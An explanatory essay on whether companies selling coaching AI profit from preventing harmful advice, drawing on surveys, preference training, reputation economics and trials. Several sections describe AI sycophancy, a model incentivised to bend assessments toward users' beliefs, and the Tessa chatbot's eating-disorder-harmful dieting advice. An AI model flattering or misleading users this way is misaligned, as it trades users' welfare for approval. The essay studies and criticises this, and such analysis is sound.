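# Do companies that build coaching AI have an incentive to prevent harmful advice?

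## Coaching AI, its users and how its makers earn money

A coaching AI is a system that people use for continuing personal advice, usually about health, work, relationships or habits. Companies sell some of these systems as coaches. Others are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, which people also use for help with emails, code and homework. Both kinds now mostly run on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text to write fluent replies. A common view is that companies that want to last will prevent harmful advice because it drives customers away. Whether this is right depends a good deal on who pays for the advice and what the company can measure.

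### Coaches and general assistants

Purpose-built AI coaches each do one job, such as helping with sleep and stress, writing training plans or giving career advice, and some carry a well-known person's name. In *The Problem With AI Life Coaching*, the self-help author Mark Manson describes trying ChatGPT as a life coach and finding that it mostly validated him. He then founded a company to build Purpose, an AI coach that he says will challenge its users' assumptions. His account is a sales pitch that ends with a free trial, and he offers no evidence that Purpose gives better advice. Still, at least one seller thinks that disagreement will attract customers.

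Many people who use AI for coaching never set out to find a coach. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) used interviews, a four-week diary and group discussions to study 18 people in the United States who turned to chatbots for emotional support. They invited users of both purpose-built and general tools, but everyone who took part used a general one. Most had started with work or school tasks and drifted towards personal matters, often without noticing. A study of 18 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but OpenAI found a similar pattern on a larger scale when it gave early testers a separate space for health questions inside ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place outside that space. The company has since let users bring connected medical records into any conversation.

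Some users turn an AI tool into a coach themselves. Newsday describes a human resources executive, Scott Criqui, who gave an AI tool a statement of his values and his personality test results, and now consults this "personal coach" before big career decisions. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to whether someone is using it as a coach.

### How many people ask for advice

In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 people for the Pew Research Center and found that about half of American adults (49%) use chatbots (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). One in five adults uses them for medical advice, and the same share uses them for diet and fitness information. One in ten uses them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship.

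Surveys that ask broader questions report higher use. KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that 29% of adults used AI for "health information and advice" at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found that 27% of online American adults use AI for personal, social or emotional purposes, including people who only wanted entertainment. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships or life choices in the previous six months, or about 10% of online adults. Larger shares of the group had at some point used AI to explore health or lifestyle questions (67%), their finances (41%), or their career or education (39%).

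More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, by OpenAI's count in July 2026. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and used an automatic classifier to find those in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% qualified. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

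Personal advice reaches an enormous number of people, but it is a modest part of what a general assistant does. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that just over 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. This affects companies' incentives. A customer who gets bad advice about a marriage may keep paying because the same product is good at spreadsheets.

Some people turn to AI because of the cost of care or a lack of access to it. Among those who had used AI for health information, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% that they had no regular provider. One participant in the study by Vecchione and colleagues had given up on therapy at $200, while a chatbot subscription can cost $20 a month. For people in that position, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be no advice.

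### Who pays

The simplest arrangement involves only the user, who asks for advice, and the developer, the company that builds and runs the product. A small coaching firm may rent its language model from a larger company, in which case both developers shape the advice. Sometimes a third party pays. An employer might buy a wellness coach for its staff, or an insurer might offer one to its members in the hope of reducing claims. The payer has its own interests. For example, an employer that provides a career coach presumably does not want it to persuade the best employees to leave.

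Developers have several ways to earn money from such a product, and many combine them:

- With a subscription, the user pays a fixed sum each month or year, however much or little they use the product.
- With a free version and paid upgrades, the company gives away a basic service and hopes that some users will pay for a better one, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
- With advertising, other firms pay to reach the users.
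- With commissions, the company takes a cut when a user buys something that the coach recommended.
- With usage charges, the user pays by the message, minute or session.
- With an institutional contract, an employer or insurer pays for a whole group of people.
- With payment by result, the seller earns its fee only if the user measurably improves.

These reward different things, from time spent in the app to a measured recovery.

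### What a company can count

Suppose a bookkeeper wants to change jobs and talks it over most evenings with a coaching AI that she pays for monthly. The company that makes it can easily measure her engagement, or how much she uses the product, by counting her messages or visits each week. It can record her satisfaction with the replies if she presses a thumbs-up button under them. It can also see whether she still subscribes after six months. The share of users who are still using or paying for a product after a given time is called its retention.

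None of these is her welfare, meaning how well her life goes over time. The company would need to know whether she found work that suits her, whether she can pay the rent on her new salary, and perhaps how well she sleeps. It could ask her in a year, though she might not answer.

The four can move together. A coach that prepares her well for one interview may earn a thumbs-up and a second month's fee, and deserve both. But suppose she makes a sound plan in three evenings, gets a job within the month and cancels. She is better off, but her cancellation lowers the company's retention rate. Suppose instead that she complains about her manager every night until the following spring, likes every reply, renews twice and never sends an application. This second outcome looks much better in the company's metrics.

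Companies present engagement as good news. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. It presents these trends as a picture of "how AI is benefiting a large swath of humanity". People may well come back more often because the product helps them, but the message count would also rise if they had grown dependent on it, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

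A proxy measure is an easily counted quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe. Measuring welfare requires proxies partly because people disagree about what welfare is. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes the three main philosophical accounts. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs suffering. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, though some count only the wants a person would have after informed and careful thought. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge and deep relationships, are good for people whatever they feel about them. The bookkeeper who complains until spring does badly on most versions of all three, because the evening's relief is small compared with the months of misery at work. The accounts conflict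 in harder cases, such as when someone knowingly trades health for a job they love.

### How preference training works

The measures matter because some of them can find their way into the product itself. A language model fresh from its first stage of training can continue a piece of text but is not yet a dependable adviser. Developers then use preference training, which adjusts the model towards replies that people, or a model of people's ratings, score higher. A common version runs like this:

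1. The developer collects questions, such as "Should I hand in my notice?"
2. The model writes two replies to each question.
3. A human rater picks the better reply.
4. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving each reply a single score.
5. The developer adjusts the first model, over many rounds, so that its replies get higher scores.

Step four usually uses a simple formula. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. So if raters choose the warmer of two otherwise equal replies 73 times in 100, warmth adds about one point to a reply's score, and step five makes warm replies more common. The same arithmetic applies to any other trait raters like, whether accuracy or flattery.

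In this version, nobody checks what later happened to a person who took the advice. The rater judges the reply soon after reading it and is often not the person with the problem. Gabriel and colleagues point out that raters' preferences can shape how a model treats people quite unlike them, and that pooling many raters' judgments tends to obscure minority views.

Developers can, however, change what the scores reward. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had the model write two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against a written statement of how the model should behave. Developers can also use feedback from users to test for failures as well as to score replies. When a user presses Claude's thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic receives the conversation. It used some of these conversations, in which older models had flattered people,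 to test whether newer models would do the same.

### Harmful advice

Harmful advice here means advice that leaves the user, or someone the user affects, worse off than competent advice would have. A bad outcome alone does not make advice harmful, since good advice sometimes turns out badly. The standard is demanding because it compares advice with competent advice rather than with no advice. A person who cannot afford a doctor may be better off with a mediocre chatbot than with nothing, but the chatbot's advice can still count as harmful.

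Harmful advice to the bookkeeper could vary widely in severity. In a dangerous case, she mentions that her heart medicine makes her sluggish in interviews, and the coach tells her to stop taking it that night. The harm may come quickly, and if she ends up in hospital, someone will probably ask what the coach told her.

Coaching AI probably gives merely poor advice much more often than seriously harmful advice. For example, it might tell a job seeker to send the same CV to sixty employers, when a good adviser would have had her write six careful applications. She might then lose two months and blame the job market rather than the AI.

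In the last example, she describes her day to the coach each evening, and the coach, having heard only her side, agrees that her manager is a bully and her colleagues are jealous. She feels better, but she also stops having lunch with the colleagues, one of whom would have recommended her for a job elsewhere. By the next year she is lonelier and still in the same job. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Anthropic gives some one-line examples, such as telling a person that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". In a case like hers, there may be no single reply that stands out in this way. Vecchione and colleagues argue that existing safety checks, which often judge a chatbot one reply at a time, largely miss harm that builds up over weeks of use.

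### When a product serves its maker

Researchers call an AI system aligned when its behaviour fits the goals and values it ought to serve. Gabriel and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or its laboratory Google DeepMind, say that alignment involves four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. They call a system misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at the expense of another, such as the developer at the expense of the user. They write that companies' commercial objectives may lead to systems that aim to keep users engaged or dependent, or to extract information from them.

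Much depends on the word "disproportionately". A company that charges a fair price for good advice gains from the user without wronging anyone. A company whose coach discouraged the bookkeeper from applying for jobs, so that she kept needing a coach, would clearly gain disproportionately. A feature such as a daily reminder falls between these cases, because it may help her keep to a plan but also raises the visit count. Gabriel and colleagues would settle such cases using principles produced by a fair public process, which hardly exists yet for coaching AI.

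They put failures that hurt the user and benefit nobody, such as technical breakdowns, in a separate category. The advice about the heart medicine belongs there. The company gains nothing from it, so it shares the user's interest in preventing it. The bookkeeper's agreeable evenings with the AI are different, because she still pays during the months that go badly for her. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, simply because the developer trained the model on replies people liked and kept the version they went on using.

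Gabriel and colleagues note that a product may also favour the user at the developer's expense, for example through privacy protections that deprive the company of valuable data. Such a product, they say, could be aligned and still fail as a business. A coach that finds the bookkeeper a job in three weeks, and so loses her subscription, runs some of the same risk.

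## The argument that harmful advice is bad for business

People who expect companies to prevent harmful advice usually reason from other products. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning will lose them, so its owner has a reason to store food safely. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) makes the economic version of this argument. If buyers can find out how safe a product is, and they prefer safe products, they will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it. Its maker also risks a damaged reputation, lawsuits and stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years therefore has good reason to invest in safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a reputation for safety probably makes it easier to hire talented people.

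### The four premises

For a coaching AI, the argument depends on four premises:

1. Someone notices the harm and correctly attributes it to the product. Harm that meets this test is traced harm.
2. Traced harm costs the company something.
3. The company acts on that cost.
4. Prevention costs less than the loss it avoids.

When all four conditions are true of a piece of harmful advice, a company that cares about profit will try to prevent it. But any of them can fail. A user may blame something else for the harm, as the job seeker with her sixty identical CVs did, or notice the harm but keep paying for the product's other uses. A complaint might never get past the support desk. Or the engineers might know what is wrong but find that fixing it would cost more than the complaints do.

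Some evidence suggests that managers respond to commercial arguments for AI ethics and safety, though often someone has to make the case to them first. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews studies of people who do this work inside companies, who often appeal to long-term profit and reputation when they ask their managers for support. In one study, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers' demand for it became visible. The review also describes research on companies that adopted ethical practices only when these suited their business incentives, so a practice with no commercial case is likely to fare worse.

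### Two readings of the question

The question of whether companies have an incentive to prevent harmful advice can mean two different things. The first concerns advice that also hurts the company, such as advice so bad that customers leave. A company that wants to succeed almost automatically has some incentive to prevent such advice, though the incentive may be too small to justify the cost of doing so.

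Or the question may be about cases where preventing harm would make the company less successful. If users enjoy a coach that always takes their side, and some would leave if it stopped, the company loses money by correcting it. Its reason to act must then be something other than profit, such as the law or its employees' consciences. Askell and colleagues take conscience seriously. They think that motives other than profit rarely push companies away from responsible development, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can be self-fulfilling.

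People debating this incentive can easily misunderstand each other if one is thinking of dangerous medical advice and the other of flattery. Both may be right, and the answer depends on how much of the harm from coaching AI is of each kind.

### Reputation theory

Economists have studied a general form of this problem, asking what stops a seller from cutting quality when buyers can't judge it before they pay and no court will enforce the seller's promises. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that a firm keeps quality up when the future profit it would lose by cheating exceeds the one-off gain.

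In their model, buyers tell each other about bad purchases at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of its supposedly high-quality goods. Even this strong penalty doesn't guarantee quality. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product, an honest firm has no future profit to lose, so it does better by selling a poor product at the good product's price for as long as it can. Firms maintain high quality only if the price stays far enough above cost to make honesty more profitable than cheating.

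Suppose a coaching company makes a profit of $10,000 a month and the interest rate is 1% a month. If that profit continued forever, it would be worth $10,000 / 0.01, or $1 million, today. If the company could save $300,000 by skimping on safety before its customers found out and left, it would lose far more in future profit than it saved. But if rivals pushed its monthly profit down to $2,000, its future profit would be worth only $200,000, so it would make more money by skimping.

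Several of Klein and Leffler's other results bear on coaching AI. A firm that expects to grow has more to lose from selling a bad product, which is reassuring about a product that is gaining users. A firm that knows it is about to close has nothing to lose, and a start-up that is running out of money is close to that position. Frequent purchases strengthen the incentive to maintain quality, and a monthly subscription lets customers leave every month. A firm with many products also has more at stake in each one if customers who get one bad product buy less of everything it sells. General assistants do many jobs, but it is doubtful that users who get bad personal advice from them use them less for other jobs.

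Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also studied sellers who can cut quality and profit from it until buyers catch on. A seller with a good name resists this temptation only if good products sell for more than they cost to make. An earlier draft, Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a simple formula for the price:

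p(q) = c(q) + r × (c(q) − c(q₀))

Here p(q) is the price of a product of quality q, c(q) is the cost of making it, c(q₀) is the cost of making the worst product that anyone is allowed to sell, and r is the interest rate for the time between purchases. The last term is the premium that keeps the seller from cutting quality. If good advice costs $12 a month per user to provide, the worst costs $7 and r is 1%, the price must be $12.05, which includes a premium of five cents a month.

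The five-cent premium assumes that customers see the true quality after one month. If they see it in any given month only with probability s, r in the formula becomes r/s. The premium rises to a dollar when s is 5%, and grows without limit as s approaches zero. Shapiro mentions that buyers may be unable to judge a product's safety features even after they own it. Personal advice is often similarly hard to judge, which makes it what economists call a credence good. A minimum standard lowers the premium. If the worst permitted service cost $10 to provide instead of $7, the premium at s = 5% would fall from a dollar to 40 cents, because the seller would have less to gain by cheating.

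Reputation can still help better firms when buyers are poor judges of quality. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, modelled buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using a product. Better firms still ended up with more customers, because fewer people left dissatisfied and word of mouth brought in more. But buyers need some way to tell products apart, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that with AI they often have none. When companies use the same language to market trustworthy and untrustworthy products, buyers discount everyone's claims equally, and a careful company struggles to profit from its care.

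Klein and Leffler's model and Shapiro's also assume that high quality costs more to make and that buyers prefer it once they can recognize it. In both, the seller is tempted to save money at the buyer's expense. With a flattering coach, customers may like the worse product better. If they never connect the flattery with the troubles it causes them, they will recommend the coach to their friends, and its reputation will improve.

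### When prevention pays

A rough condition brings these points together. Over a year, prevention pays when

N · h · d · L > F + N · g

where:

- N is the number of users.
- h is the share of users whom the advice harms.
- d is the chance that someone traces a given harm to the product.
- L is the company's average loss per traced harm, including lost customers, refunds and any damages it has to pay.
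- F is the fixed cost of prevention, such as testing and retraining the model.
- g is the revenue per user that the company gains from the pleasing advice, and would give up by correcting it.

The left side is the company's expected loss if it does nothing, and the right side is the cost of preventing the harm.

Suppose a company has 100,000 users. In a year, its advice harms 1% of them, or 1,000 people, who lose $1,000 each. If 5% of these harms, or 50 cases, are traced to the product and each costs the company $2,000, its expected loss is $100,000. Prevention would cost $150,000: $50,000 in engineering work plus a dollar of revenue per user. The company therefore saves $50,000 by doing nothing, while its users lose $1 million.

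If someone traced 10% of the harms instead, the expected loss would be $200,000 and the company would act, since the threshold for acting is 7.5%. Users are harmed just as much at 5% as at 10%, but at 10% more of them, or their doctors or families, have worked out what went wrong.

The extra dollar of revenue matters just as much. Without it, prevention would cost only $50,000, and the company would act even if people traced just 5% of the harms. If the harmful advice annoyed users, so that correcting it brought in an extra dollar from each, g would be −$1. The incentive would then be nearly automatic, because the company would come out $50,000 ahead even if nobody ever traced any harm.

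Large companies can spread the fixed cost over more users, but that doesn't always make prevention profitable. Dividing both sides of the inequality by N gives h · d · L > F/N + g. In the example with 5% traced, the left side is 0.01 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $1, which equals g. Because F/N is always above zero, prevention would lose money however many users the company gained. If g were zero, prevention would be profitable for any company with more than 50,000 users. A large company can easily pay for testing, but it also has more revenue to lose when it stops pleasing people.

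The condition is crude because real losses don't rise evenly with complaints. The first 49 might cost the company almost nothing, and the next might become national news. The condition also leaves out the option of preventing only some of the harm. More importantly, a company needs to know h and d to apply it, and it may learn about harm mainly from complaints. The company in the example hears of 50 cases out of 1,000 and could easily conclude that its advice is twenty times safer than it is. Askell and colleagues point out that a company with a mistaken view of its product's risks will spend less on safety than its own customers would want.

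### Four kinds of harmful advice

The incentive differs a great deal from one kind of harm to another.

| Kind of harm | Example | The company's incentive to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Traced | A coach tells a user to stop taking her heart medicine, and she ends up in hospital | Usually strong, because d and L are both high |
| Unnoticed | A job seeker follows a poor plan for two months and blames the job market | Weak, because d is close to zero |
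| Liked by the user | A coach agrees every evening that a user's colleagues are against her | Weak or reversed, because g is positive |
| Borne by third parties | A coach hears one side of a quarrel and encourages a man to cut off his brother | Weak, because the brother is not a customer |

The same advice can harm a user without her noticing and also harm other people. If a coaching AI tells a user every evening that her colleagues are against her, she probably doesn't notice the harm to herself, and her colleagues may suffer as well.

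### Tessa

An organization can act very fast once someone has traced a problem to its product. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, was closing its helpline and promoting Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders, which a company called Cass operated as a free service. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in the field who had had an eating disorder herself, tried the chatbot. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This is common dieting advice, but focusing on weight loss can make an eating disorder worse.

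Maxwell described the conversation on social media. She said that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie, then deleted their post when she sent them screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). Alexis Conason, a psychologist, reproduced the problem. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours after it received the screenshots.

The original Tessa could only send replies its designers had written. Cass later added a feature that could generate new ones. NEDA said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass's founder said it was part of their contract.

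The case fits the argument well, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Maxwell knew the subject, and she told Michigan Public that the advice "might sound benign to the general listener". A person who had come to Tessa for help might not have seen anything wrong. NEDA also had no paying subscribers to lose by withdrawing Tessa, while a company that depended on it for revenue would have had a harder choice.

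In October 2022, before Maxwell complained, the head of another eating disorders organization, Monika Ostroff, sent in screenshots of Tessa urging her to choose "healthy" snacks over chips. The wording soon disappeared, but Tessa stayed online. Cass's founder said the company had also corrected a reply from the new feature earlier in 2023. Private complaints led to small fixes, and NEDA withdrew Tessa only after a public row.

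### Harm to customers and harm to others

Better evidence on how much companies lose when harm is traced to them comes from finance. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines how share prices moved when British regulators announced that they had punished a listed company for misconduct. Between 2001 and January 2011, the regulators normally announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned of both at once. The researchers excluded cases in which the news was already public. They treated any loss in a company's market value beyond what it had to pay in fines and compensation as damage to its reputation.

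This damage was nearly nine times the size of the fines, and it came from misconduct that hurt customers or investors. When the misconduct hurt people who did not trade with the company, as money laundering does, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, found something similar for companies that broke environmental rules. In both older and more recent data, the average damage to reputation was too small to distinguish from zero.

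Banks and polluters are quite different from companies that build coaching AI, but the results support the second premise when the victims are customers. They provide little evidence about the first premise, because Armour and colleagues studied only cases that a regulator had already investigated and publicized. They also found that the damage was smaller for larger firms, so it may be smaller when the adviser is a general assistant from one of the biggest AI companies.

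The results are less encouraging for the people around the user. The brother in the table may never learn that a coaching AI had a part in the quarrel. If he does, he has no subscription to cancel, and the user may be pleased with the advice. Economists call such harm to outsiders a negative externality, and Askell and colleagues expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

### What alarms customers and what harms them

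A common objection to this argument is that commercial pressure makes companies prevent advice that alarms their customers, which is not always the advice that harms them. Companies learn of problems through complaints, cancellations and news stories, which all depend on someone being alarmed. Advice to stop taking heart medicine is both alarming and harmful, but a mediocre job-hunting plan harms the user without alarming anyone. A blunt, accurate remark that a user has treated a colleague badly may upset her but do her good.

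A company that went by complaints alone might soften the blunt remark and leave the mediocre plan unchanged. It might also make its coach refuse all questions about medicines, which would lead to fewer embarrassing screenshots but give a person who can't afford a doctor less help than before. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that some kinds of safety research may interest the public more than others, and so do more for a company's reputation. The problems that interest the public are not always the most dangerous ones.

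Defenders of the argument can reply that outsiders can change what alarms people. Tessa's dieting tips looked ordinary until Maxwell explained what they could do to someone with an eating disorder. Journalists, doctors and researchers can do the same for other products. This works best when a screenshot can show the harm, which it can't when the harm comes from a year of conversations with an AI that keeps agreeing with the user.

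Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show mathematically that a company's wish to look reliable can itself produce sycophancy. In their model, a company advertises how accurate its AI is, perhaps based on its results in mathematics, and a user asks about something else. She doesn't know how good the AI is on her topic, so she judges it by its answers and sometimes checks one. The company wants the AI to seem as accurate on that topic as advertised, and it earns nothing directly from agreeing with her.

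Suppose the bookkeeper expects to find a new job in three months, while the AI's best estimate is seven. The answer the company wants the AI to give depends on which answers she would check. If she is equally likely to check any answer, the company does best by exaggerating, perhaps to nine months, because a very well-informed adviser would depart further from what she already thought. But people tend to look harder at answers that surprise them. If she would check an answer of seven months with a friend in recruitment, but not an answer of four, the company may prefer an answer closer to her own guess. A check is bad for the company even when the AI has been truthful, because a less accurate AI tends to give answers further from the truth.

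In one of Cheng and Reshidi's numerical examples, the user rarely checks answers close to what she expected and checks about a quarter of the very surprising ones. The company's best policy is then to shift about 85% of the AI's assessments towards what she already believes. The sycophancy fades as the AI's accuracy on her topic approaches the advertised level, but no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy.

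This result is theoretical, not a finding about any real company. It assumes that users know how the company has set up its AI to report and that they draw the correct statistical conclusions from each answer, although real users are less careful. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who trusts reputation to keep advice honest, because the company in the model cares only about its reputation for accuracy. Cheng and Reshidi point out that a developer could remove every reward for agreement from training and the incentive would remain.

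## Whether users can recognise harmful advice

A company loses customers over harmful advice only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the product. People who fall ill after a restaurant meal can often do this, because the illness comes quickly and they have only a few meals to suspect. It is much harder for someone who takes poor advice about a career or a marriage.

### Credence goods

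Shoppers can judge some qualities of a product before they pay, such as the colour of a shirt, and others soon afterwards, such as the taste of a meal. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, pointed out that normal use never reveals some qualities. Their example was removing an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so they must take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary. A credence good is a service like this, whose quality the buyer cannot reliably judge even after using it.

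*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) analyses markets in which the seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. In its basic model, a driver whose car still won't start knows that the repair was inadequate. If the car does start, she can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. The user of a coaching AI often knows less than this driver, because he may never find out whether the advice worked.

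Suppose a coaching AI mistakenly tells the bookkeeper to stay in her job until she has earned another qualification. Two years may pass before she notices any harm, and by then she may barely remember the conversation. She also never finds out what would have happened if she had applied for jobs straight away. Her career depends on many other things too, such as the job market, her manager and her health, so she has little reason to suspect the coach if she has a bad year.

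Some personal advice is easy to judge. If a coach recommends a stretch that hurts a user's back, she will know by the evening that the advice was bad. Other people can recognise harm that the user misses, as Sharon Maxwell did with Tessa's dieting tips, but most users have no expert checking the advice they get.

### Acting on advice without knowing whether it helped

Users might still protect themselves if they treated an AI's advice with caution, but a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, suggests that most people act on it quite readily (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the British population. Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most popular models. Most discussed a problem with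 their own health, work or relationships, while a randomly assigned control group discussed a hobby or interest.

The researchers also varied the instructions they gave the model for the personal conversations. Some versions put more emphasis on safety, some asked for concrete steps rather than general advice, and some included the person's background and questionnaire answers. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

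Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed them. Giving the model personal information raised the rate in the first group from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but the model had only a few facts about each person, whereas a coaching AI may remember months of conversations.

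People did not become noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% followed the advice even when it had serious consequences or was hard to reverse. Participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have exaggerated how much they did. All of them had also read a warning to treat the advice with caution.

The advice in this trial mostly seems to have been safe. A second AI model screened every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful. The researchers later read the replies it had flagged, and those with potentially harmful advice made up 0.09% of all the replies the chatbot had written. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. These figures leave out any harmful replies that the filter missed. Because the filter replaced the ones it caught, the trial doesn't show whether users would have noticed them.

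Training the filter showed how hard it is to judge advice. The researchers asked clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors to grade thousands of sample replies from safe to severely harmful, using written criteria. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, depending on the subject, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then excluded the least consistent graders and the most disputed replies. Extreme cases were easier to judge, and the finished filter could tell clearly safe replies from clearly harmful ones 96% of the time. Experts probably disagree most about advice that is merely poor, and users have neither the experts' training nor the written criteria.

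The trial also measured well-being, using questionnaires on topics including mood, sleep and anxiety. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so personal advice had produced no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies.

The participants would have had trouble discovering this for themselves. Asked whether the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The gap was just as large when the advice was about a hobby, so the higher ratings don't show that the advice itself worked. Perhaps doing almost anything constructive lifts people's mood, or perhaps people who are ready to make a change are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

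The same problem arises when people get worse. In each group, about 6–8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the follow-up. One of them might have blamed the chatbot's advice about her marriage, or thought that she would have felt even worse without it, but she couldn't have known which was true. The researchers could rule out a large effect only because they had a control group, in which symptoms worsened about as often.

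An ordinary user has no control group to show how things would have gone with different advice. The company that makes the product could create one by following up users who received different versions. Ratings given straight after a conversation can't replace this follow-up, because people often like and trust an AI that flatters them.

Luettgau and colleagues studied single conversations with a filtered chatbot, which is a mild test. They did not recruit people in crisis or study months of use. Their results are encouraging about how often a popular AI model gives dangerous advice to ordinary people, but they give little reason to think that users would recognise it.

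### What experts find that users might miss

Harmful advice is easier to identify in medicine, because specialists can often agree on what a competent adviser would have recommended. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 test cases based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Each case came with dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated how much good or harm each action would do. An AI system could fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needed.

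The current version of the study, with tests run up to June 2026, focuses on 20 language models and four AI tools built for clinicians. A doctor who simply followed a system's recommendations would have risked severe harm to the patient in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools did best. Errors counted as severe only if all three physicians rated them so.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which can be hard for users to notice because a missing recommendation gives them nothing to object to. Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Suppose a man asks about his tiredness and receives sound advice about sleep, but the AI fails to suggest the blood test that would have revealed his anaemia. He may sleep a little better and be grateful for the advice while remaining anaemic.

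The study included an experiment in which 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They did better with access to an AI model than with only conventional resources, but they often left out appropriate recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had included them all, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the AI's own advice. Some may have thought that details such as follow-up visits were too obvious to write down. Even so, trained doctors had difficulty picking out what mattered in advice about their own profession, and a patient would presumably find it harder.

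The 24.6% and the 0.09% from the British trial measure different things, so they don't show that medical advice is hundreds of times more dangerous. Wu and colleagues used difficult cases and counted everything a thorough consultation should have included. Their strict automated grader often marked a recommendation as missing when the AI had only implied it. Luettgau and colleagues dealt with everyday problems and judged single replies, where an omission is hard to see. Together, the two studies suggest that an AI can rarely say anything alarming and still quite often give worse advice than a competent expert would.

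Wu and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Every model did better than that, so neither of the earlier results means that people would be better off without the AI. People with no doctor to ask therefore have even less reason to complain about what the advice left out.

### Business advice in Kenya

An early field experiment shows that advice can leave people measurably worse off while they keep using its source. In 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya and gave about half of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp. It ran on GPT-4, with instructions to suggest practical steps for Kenyan businesses with limited resources. The others received links to business training guides, which earlier research suggested they would hardly use. The researchers then tracked both groups'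 revenues and profits for about two months.

The current version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable effect on average. But businesses that had been doing worse than the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse because of the AI. Those that had been doing better may have gained more than 15%, though this estimate is less certain.

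The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but used different parts of it. An earlier draft, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), reports that the weaker group tended to choose generic suggestions. In the final data, about 41% of weaker businesses without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes. Access to the AI raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Cutting prices is a poor idea if it doesn't bring in enough new customers, and advertising costs money. Stronger businesses more often found advice that suited them. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions a car-wash owner who began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

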